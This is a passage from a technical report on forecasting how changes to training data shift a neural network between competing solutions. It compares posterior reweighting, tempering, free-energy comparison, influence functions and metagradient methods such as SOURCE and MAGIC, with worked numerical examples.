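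The problem is worse in large networks. Suppose the new data raise the excess loss by 10% throughout a region. If the region has an LLC of 100, the effective sample size after reweighting is about 44% of the original draws, but with an LLC of 1,000 it is 0.025%. Reweighting also isn't always better than linear response. In the earlier example with two quadratic losses, linear response was exact for w at every h, but reweighting fails once the new minimum lies outside the region covered by the original draws.

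The main risk at a transition is that the draws miss a region. If V's share is 0.1%, 200 independent draws have an 82% chance of including none from V. The estimate of V's share is then zero at every h, because reweighting can't add draws from V. The effective number of draws doesn't show this if ΔL barely varies within U, because all 200 draws then keep nearly equal weights.

If exactly one draw lands in V and has a typical ΔL, reweighting puts the crossing at h = 0.053 instead of 0.069, which would be a useful warning of the coming jump. But at h = 0.1 that draw carries 99% of the weight, so any other estimate about V depends on a single network. A local sampler around U never gets such a draw.

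### Reaching the other region

Tempering is the standard remedy in physics for a sampler that can't cross between regions. It runs several samplers side by side at different inverse temperatures. The ones at low inverse temperature move freely, and the ones at high inverse temperature explore each region in detail. Every so often, two neighbouring samplers at inverse temperatures t₁ and t₂, with current losses L₁ and L₂, exchange their networks with probability

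min(1, exp((t₁ − t₂)(L₁ − L₂)))

This rule preserves each sampler's posterior and lets a network from V reach the coldest sampler. The number of samplers needed is very roughly √λ times the logarithm of the temperature ratio, where λ is the LLC. With an LLC of 100, going from nβ = 100 to 200,000 would take about 76 samplers.

Tempering has difficulty with first-order transitions. If the typical loss jumps at some temperature, the samplers on either side of the jump hold networks with very different losses and almost never exchange them. Tempering also does little to help find a solution that is even rarer at low inverse temperature. The Gaussian pull towards the trained network must be weak enough for a sampler to move away from it. In *Linear Response Estimators*, Elliott and Murfet note that the standard guarantees that SGLD explores a whole posterior rely on assumptions that probably don't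 hold for degenerate losses.

A peak in the response to temperature may be a sign that a second solution exists, even before anyone changes the data. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) examined mixture models, reduced-rank regression and neural networks at a range of inverse temperatures. In all three, the response peaked where the posterior fluctuated between competing configurations. Such a peak would not show how much new data it would take for the posterior to favor the second solution.

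Thermodynamic integration avoids the crossing altogether, provided one already has a network from each region. The researcher samples around each network separately, with the same Gaussian pull, at a series of inverse temperatures t from 0 to nβ. At t = 0 the loss has no effect, so both local posteriors are Gaussians of the same size and have the same free energy. The free energy then rises with t at a rate equal to the average loss, which gives

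F_V − F_U = ∫ (⟨L⟩_V,t − ⟨L⟩_U,t) dt, from t = 0 to nβ

The odds of V against U are exp(−(F_V − F_U)). Estimating this difference might take ten or twenty sampling runs per network. It also requires very accurate losses when nβ is large. At nβ = 200,000, a constant error of 0.0001 in the difference between the average losses changes the log odds by 20. The estimate also includes only the posterior probability close to the two chosen networks, and one solution may have many more such neighbourhoods than the other.

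### Measuring again along the way

Instead of extrapolating from h = 0, a researcher can measure the susceptibility χ(h) at a series of mixtures and add up the results. The change in ⟨φ⟩ between 0 and H is exactly

nβ · ∫ χ(h) dh, from h = 0 to H

In the two-region model with V at 0.1%, six exact measurements at h = 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, joined by straight lines, give a rise of 0.94. The true rise is 0.96, and linear response from h = 0 gives 0.01. The measurements must be closer together than the width of the transition, which is about 0.044 here and shrinks as nβ grows.

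Hitchcock and colleagues came closest to this. They trained a transformer to learn grids containing a path from bottom to top, using an even mixture of densities from 0.35 to 0.6. They then sampled a separate local posterior for each density, using only data of that density. They centred the Gaussian term of every posterior on the same trained network, so they didn't need to retrain it. Early in training, the susceptibility was negative at densities below about 0.475 and positive at higher ones. A slope measured at one end of the range would therefore have had the wrong sign at the other.

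They didn't integrate these slopes, and the total would not have been meaningful because their observable changed along the path. At each density h, the observable was the loss on grids of that density. A forecast would need a fixed observable, such as the loss on one set of grids.

The data in this experiment have their own phase transition. On an infinite grid, a path first appears at a density of about 0.593. Hitchcock and colleagues saw nothing unusual in the susceptibilities near that density, probably because a 16×16 grid is too small. They hadn't designed the experiment to look for this transition.

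For each density and checkpoint, they ran 12 chains of 10,240 steps and kept only the last 512 steps of each. With 256 grids per step, each measurement processed about 31 million grids, whereas the whole training run processed about 17 million. For this network, retraining at each density would have taken less compute than sampling there. One advantage of sampling is that the same run can be used to test many perturbations, which Hitchcock and colleagues point out adds little compute.

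Repeated measurement would also help with patterning, because the data could then be chosen in steps. Elliott and Murfet describe patterning as a linearised inverse problem. The data determine the posterior averages, and patterning inverts only the derivative of this relation at the current data.

Suppose a developer wants V to hold 90% of the posterior. Starting from equal weights, the linear formula gives h = 0.016, which brings V to 83%. Measuring the slope again and correcting h brings V to 89%, and a third round brings it to 90%. If V starts at 0.1%, the slope is so small that the formula gives h = 9, or nine times as much new data as the mixture can hold, when the correct value is 0.091. Patterning therefore prescribes too large a change when linear response underestimates the change's effect. The developer would reach the target in about ten steps by changing h by at most 0.01 at a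 time and measuring the slope after each step.

All of this assumes that each measurement covers both regions. If every local posterior stays in U, the integral will miss the jump even if each slope is correct for U. In the magnet at K = 1.5, integrating along the negative valley from a field of 0 to 0.2 gives a magnetisation of −0.65. The equilibrium value is 0.92, because the negative state is no longer dominant. The value for the old region can still be more relevant for a network that continues training from its current parameters, because the network might stay in that region, much as a cold magnet does.

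Sweeping the data mixture in both directions would reveal the second region. A researcher could train one network on the original data and another on the fully changed data, then gradually shift each network's mixture towards the other's, briefly retraining at every step. If the two paths give different averages at the same mixture, there are at least two solutions. This requires one extra full training run, which susceptibilities were meant to avoid, but one run takes much less compute than a new run for every mixture.

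### Comparing known solutions

Once a researcher has a network from each solution, the free energy formula can forecast which of them the posterior will favour. At β = 1, its leading terms give

log odds of V at h = n·(L_U − L_V) + (λ_U − λ_V)·log n

with every loss and LLC measured on the mixture h. Each mixture requires a loss and an LLC for each solution, preferably after a little retraining so that each network sits at a minimum for the new data.

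Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, U has a loss of 0.300 and an LLC of 60, and V has a loss of 0.302 and an LLC of 50. The log odds of V at h = 0 are −200 + 115 = −85, so its share is around 10⁻³⁷. No sampler would come across it, and linear response predicts no change. If the new data favour V by 0.05 per example and the LLCs stay the same, each extra 1% of new data raises the log odds by 50. The two solutions have equal weight at h = 0.017, and V's share rises from 10% to 90% as h increases by 0.0009 around that point.

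Even if the neglected terms shifted the log odds by 10, the predicted crossing would move by only 0.002. This error shrinks as n grows, so the free energy forecast improves with n, whereas linear response gets worse near a transition. The forecast does need accurate losses, because an error of 0.001 in the difference between them would move the crossing by 0.02, which is more than the predicted value itself.

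If both solutions fit the new data equally well, the losses cancel and the forecast depends on a small difference between two LLCs, which sampling errors could easily exceed. A researcher could also estimate each free energy directly with Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which needs only one sampling run per solution, at β = 1/log n. But WBIC also has random errors, so it doesn't solve the problem when the two free energies are nearly equal.

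Wang and Murfet made part of this comparison when they measured the LLCs of counting and nesting networks on their changed datasets. Both times, the solution whose LLC fell relative to the other's became more common after retraining. So the comparison at the actual mixture gave the right direction even where their prediction for the counting solution had failed. These are only two cases, and the formula did much worse at explaining how many runs learned each rule. But they suggest that measuring both solutions on the final dataset is a good check before an expensive training run.

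The method works best for a first-order transition between two well-separated solutions. A continuous transition involves only one region, so there aren't two free energies to compare.

### Bifurcation models

A comparison of free energies doesn't show when a region stops being a valley at all, which is what matters for a network that stays where it is. A bifurcation model describes how valleys appear, merge and vanish as conditions change. One of the simplest is the potential

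x⁴/4 − a·x²/2 − b·x

where x is some measured property of the network, and a and b depend on the data. It has two valleys when 4a³ is greater than 27b², and one otherwise. A researcher could measure x at several mixtures, fit a and b as straight-line functions of h, and calculate where a valley will vanish. The cost is mostly that of the measurements, since there are only four numbers to fit.

Wang and Murfet mention this kind of mathematics as an analogy from developmental biology, where Rand and colleagues (2021) use it to describe how cells take on different fates. Wang and Murfet don't fit such a model to a network, and nobody else appears to have fitted one to a network's response to its data.

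Bifurcation theory also suggests a way to predict where a valley will vanish from slopes measured in a single region. Near that point, 1/slope² normally falls linearly to zero. In the magnet at K = 1.5, the slope in the negative valley is 0.77 at a field of 0.10 and 1.24 at 0.15. A line through the two values of 1/slope² reaches zero at a field of 0.18, whereas the valley vanishes at 0.21. This is a decent forecast from two local measurements, both made before the slope became very steep. It would be less reliable with noisy slopes, and a real sampler might escape from a shallow valley before it vanishes. We also can't tell from this line which state comes next, or that the positive valley has been the deeper one since the field passed zero.

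Finding all the candidates is the hardest part of a region-level forecast, because new data can favour a solution that fitted poorly before. Longer task lists had this effect in the regression experiment of Carroll and colleagues. The most direct way to find such a solution is to train a few networks on the changed data and see what they learn.

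## Predicting large changes from the training run

Forecasts from the posterior help a developer only if training ends in a region of high posterior probability. Other methods avoid that assumption by differentiating the training process itself. They come from research on training data attribution, which estimates how a network would have turned out if some examples had been missing from its data.

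### Removing groups of examples

Researchers predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the classical influence function's estimates for each example. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested this method on many types of group in a range of real datasets in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). The predicted effects correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects, even when the predicted sizes were far off. Their theoretical analysis shows that this correlation arises only in certain settings.

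An original calculation shows how a prediction can rank groups of data correctly by their effect but get the size of the effect wrong. Suppose a model estimates the mean of a dataset, and a group that makes up a fraction p of the data has an average d below that mean. Removing the group raises the mean by pd/(1 − p), but the influence function predicts pd. It still ranks groups of equal size correctly at any p. Its prediction is 20% too small when the group is a fifth of the data and 50% too small when it is half.

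*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* adds the next term of the expansion.

In the example, this changes the prediction to pd(1 + p), which is 4% too small for a fifth of the data and 25% too small for half. This 2019 paper also reports a test with logistic regression on 10,000 synthetic examples. For groups of various sizes, the second-order predictions correlated better with the results of retraining than the first-order ones did. But logistic regression has no competing minima, so the test doesn't cover cases where removing a group sends training to a different solution.

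*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that influence estimates for neural networks often match the results of retraining poorly. They are a good approximation of how the trained network would change if it adapted to the new data while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. An influence function therefore describes the neighbourhood of one trained network, as a local posterior does.

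### Differentiating through training

Unrolled differentiation treats the training run as one formula and differentiates its result. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives one training example a weight of 1 + ε, so setting ε = −1 removes it. For plain stochastic gradient descent, the derivative with respect to ε can be derived in three steps.

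1. Each time the example appears in a batch, the extra weight shifts the parameters by −(η/B)·ε·g, where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and g the gradient of the example's loss.
2. Every later training step multiplies that shift by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at that step.
3. The sum of all the shifts, as they stand at the end of training, gives the derivative of the final parameters. The chain rule turns it into the derivative of any smooth measurement.

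With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step multiplies a small shift in the weights by 0.95 in a direction where the loss has a curvature of 0.5, so only 0.6% of the shift remains after 100 steps. If the curvature is −0.5, the factor is 1.05 and the shift grows about 130-fold over the same 100 steps. Training therefore shrinks small shifts in directions where the loss curves upwards, preserves them in flat directions, and amplifies them where the loss curves downwards.

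Because the result depends on the path, it reflects when an example appeared and when training stopped. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also notes that the method can capture the order of the batches and doesn't require the network to have converged. The derivative separates into contributions from each step. Lee and colleagues found their critical windows by retraining, but these contributions can be used to estimate such windows from a single run.

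The obstacle is memory, since the exact calculation needs every intermediate state of the network. The largest network to which anyone had applied it, as far as Bae and colleagues knew, had 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps then multiplies the example's gradient by

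(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ

This expression is about 1/σ in steep directions, as in the influence function, and about ηK in flat ones, where the effect accumulates. Bae and colleagues point out that it behaves much like 1/(σ + 1/(ηK)), which is an influence function with damping. A damped influence function therefore approximates a training run of limited length.

The same comparison applies to the Gaussian pull in a local posterior, in a calculation that is also original to this report. Near a quadratic minimum, the response of one example's loss to extra weight on another contains the factor 1/(σ + γ/(nβ)). The pull therefore acts like stopping training when the learning rate times the number of steps, ηK, reaches nβ/γ. With Wang and Murfet's settings for their language model, this is 0.1, or 100 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. A susceptibility of this kind resembles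 the response to a short continuation of training more than the response to a full new run.

To test SOURCE, Bae and colleagues retrained networks with up to 120 million parameters on 100 random subsets of the data and compared the predicted and actual rankings of the outcomes. SOURCE usually ranked the outcomes better than influence functions did, and its advantage was clearest for networks stopped after three epochs and for those trained on two datasets in turn. Because these tests compared only rankings, a developer can't learn from them how accurate the predicted amounts are.

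### An exact derivative for a large network

A metagradient is the derivative of a trained network's output with respect to a choice made before training, such as the weight of each example. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to compute it exactly for networks with billions of parameters trained for thousands of steps.

Their algorithm, REPLAY, works backwards from the final network, applying the chain rule one step at a time. It needs the earlier states in reverse order but saves only a few of them. It recovers a missing state by restarting training from the nearest earlier saved one, with exactly the same batches and random choices. If it splits each stretch of training into k segments, a run of T steps needs on the order of k·log_k(T) saved states and 1 + log_k(T) times the computation of the original training. With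 k = 16 and T = 4,096, that is about 48 saved states and four times the computation.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used this derivative to predict the effect of removing data. They fixed the initial weights and the data order so that the prediction applied to one particular network rather than the average over many runs. They then removed random subsets, retrained, and compared the actual and predicted test losses.

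| Network | Share of data removed | Rank correlation, MAGIC | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2B, a language model, on instruction data | 1% | 0.97 | No better than guessing |

The predicted losses were also close to the true ones in absolute terms, which is stronger evidence than a good ranking. Accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. They attribute this to curvature in the response, which bends away from a straight line even though the derivative at the full dataset is essentially right.

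Random removal is a mild test because it hardly changes the mix of data, even when many images are removed. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and dropping a random 20% of them typically shifts the average of any per-image quantity by only about 0.2% of its spread between images. Removing every picture of a dog would shift many such averages far more, although dogs are only 10% of the data. The results therefore don't establish that the method could predict the effect of an intervention like Wang and Murfet's, which reweighted a whole class of tokens.

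For each output that a researcher wants to predict, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training, but it covers every training example at once. Wang and Murfet's transformer has 16 heads, so predicting one output per head would take as much compute as 48 to 80 training runs. Their susceptibilities took the equivalent of about 500. The comparison is rough because a posterior average over one head's parameters isn't an output of a single trained network, so a researcher would have to choose a substitute.

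Engstrom and colleagues also used metagradients to make large changes in small steps. They computed the derivative, added or removed copies of some examples according to its sign, retrained, and repeated. In DataComp, a competition to select training data for models that match images with captions, their selection beat the previous best by about as much as the previous best had beaten randomly selected data. As with patterning in steps, the derivative only has to be accurate near the current dataset at each step.

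### Metasmoothness

For standard training procedures, REPLAY often returned infinite or otherwise useless derivatives. Engstrom and colleagues attributed this to the response itself, which can be so jagged that its slope at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. They call a procedure metasmooth if its derivative changes only slowly as the data change.

To measure this, they train a network three times, once on the original data, once on data changed by a small step, and once on data changed by two such steps in the same direction. They check whether each parameter moved the same way in the second step as in the first. They score agreement as 1 and disagreement as −1, then average the scores, giving more weight to parameters that moved further overall. A result near 1 means the parameter changes kept going in the same direction.

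The main test applied random perturbations to the pixels of 1,000 training images for a ResNet-9. Standard training procedures scored poorly for smoothness. Scores improved with a wider network, a scaled-down final output, and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales internal activity) placed before the nonlinear steps instead of after them. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly, and the smoother procedures were also much easier to steer with metagradients.

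The linear range depends partly on choices the developer controls, and three training runs give a rough check of it, but only for one direction of change. A random change to some pixels is unlikely to push a run towards a competing solution, whereas a developer's intervention may do so. If the developer makes the training procedure smoother, the derivative describes the smoother procedure rather than the original.

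Ilyas and Engstrom work around this problem by training for a few hundred steps first and differentiating only what follows. This fits a result of Kwok and colleagues, recounted in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, that training is highly sensitive to small changes in the parameters early on and much less so later. But the workaround leaves out the effect of the earliest data, which may determine which of two solutions training reaches.

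### Predicting the spread over seeds

Training on the same data with another random seed can give a different network. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict how changing the data alters the whole distribution of outcomes. They train several networks, compute the derivative for each, and shift each network's output by its predicted change. The shifted outputs approximate the outputs of new runs on the changed data.

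The average prediction across training runs can hide the most important effect of removing an example. In a one-dimensional regression task, removing one example shifted the average most, but removing another shifted it only modestly and made the runs disagree far more. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues picked examples whose removal should reduce the variation between runs with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

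This matters for the bracket-matching networks, where a developer needs to know what share of runs will learn nesting. The main experiments of Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't test cases where runs split like this, and shifting each run by its own derivative could easily fail in such cases.

The rough model from the bracket task shows why. In that model, a run nests if its random leaning exceeds a threshold, and new data shift every leaning equally. Unless a run is exactly at the threshold, a tiny shift doesn't change the rule it learns, so its own derivative is zero. But the share of runs that nest has a slope of 0.35. These numbers are again an original calculation.

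| Shift in leaning | True share that nests | Prediction from the slope of the share | Prediction from each run's derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 48% | 31% |
| 1 | 69% | 66% | 31% |
| 2 | 93% | 101% | 31% |

If the outcome changes steeply but smoothly at the threshold, averaging the derivatives works in principle. But nearly all of the average comes from a few borderline runs with very large derivatives, which a small sample would probably miss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note the related problem that the derivative diverges if training converges to a saddle point.

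A posterior that covers both regions has an advantage here, because its covariance includes the between-region term and so gives the slope of the share directly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, at low temperature, the influence function gives the best small shift for turning samples from the old posterior into samples from the new one. However, the theorem assumes that the reweighted example has the same loss at every global minimum, which excludes data that favour one minimum over another.

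### Repeating the same continuation

Before trying to predict a network's response, it helps to know whether that response is repeatable. *Response-Relevant Information* measured this in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97.

The experiment used 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs. Training continued from each checkpoint for 200 steps, once with weight decay tripled and once with it unchanged. Both continuations used the same batches, so any difference between them came from tripling the weight decay. The experiment repeated this pair three times per checkpoint, with new batches each time, and recorded the difference in log test loss.

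Excluding stable differences between runs, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in the response after 500 steps, and differences between repetitions accounted for the other 7%. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000, because variation between repetitions grew much faster than variation between checkpoints. So a forecast for a single continuation becomes less accurate over time, even if it is right on average.

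The next test was whether a network's response can be predicted from its current state. Within a run, fifteen measurements of the weights, internal activity and gradients helped to predict responses beyond what the loss and the size of the weights already showed. When checkpoints from different runs were matched, adding these measurements reduced the mismatch in response by 16%, but 30% of control trials with partly shuffled measurements did at least as well. The experiment gives no good evidence, then, that the measurements identify equivalent checkpoints across runs.

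The study covers one small task and changed the optimiser rather than the data, so it doesn't measure how reliable susceptibilities are. But the same paired design would work with a change in the data and provide the reproducibility test that susceptibilities lack. Drawing more samples from a posterior can't replace this test, because it doesn't show how much actual continuations of the training run differ.

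### A fork early in the run

A derivative through training can account for path dependence that an equilibrium posterior leaves out, such as a network staying in its old solution after the data change, much as a cold magnet shows hysteresis. But the derivative still gives only a first-order prediction around one path. Exact reweighting, which works for posterior samples, isn't possible for a training run because nobody can write down the probability that training reaches a given network.

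Linear prediction can fail badly even in one dimension, as a calculation done for this report shows. Let the loss be w⁴/4 − w²/2, with minima at −1 and 1, and let new data add a tilt −hw. Training follows the gradient from w = −0.01 and, without a tilt, ends at −1. The derivative of the end point with respect to h is 0.5 at h = 0, so the linear prediction for a tilt of 0.02 is an end point of −0.99. But any tilt above about 0.01 outweighs the initial push to the left, so the run ends near 1.

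A local posterior around −1 would give the same slope of 0.5 at large nβ, so comparing the two methods would not reveal the error. But partway through the run, the derivative of w with respect to h rises to about 38, then falls back to 0.5 as the network settles. A researcher who recorded the derivative throughout training would see this peak and know that a small change in the data could have made the network settle elsewhere.
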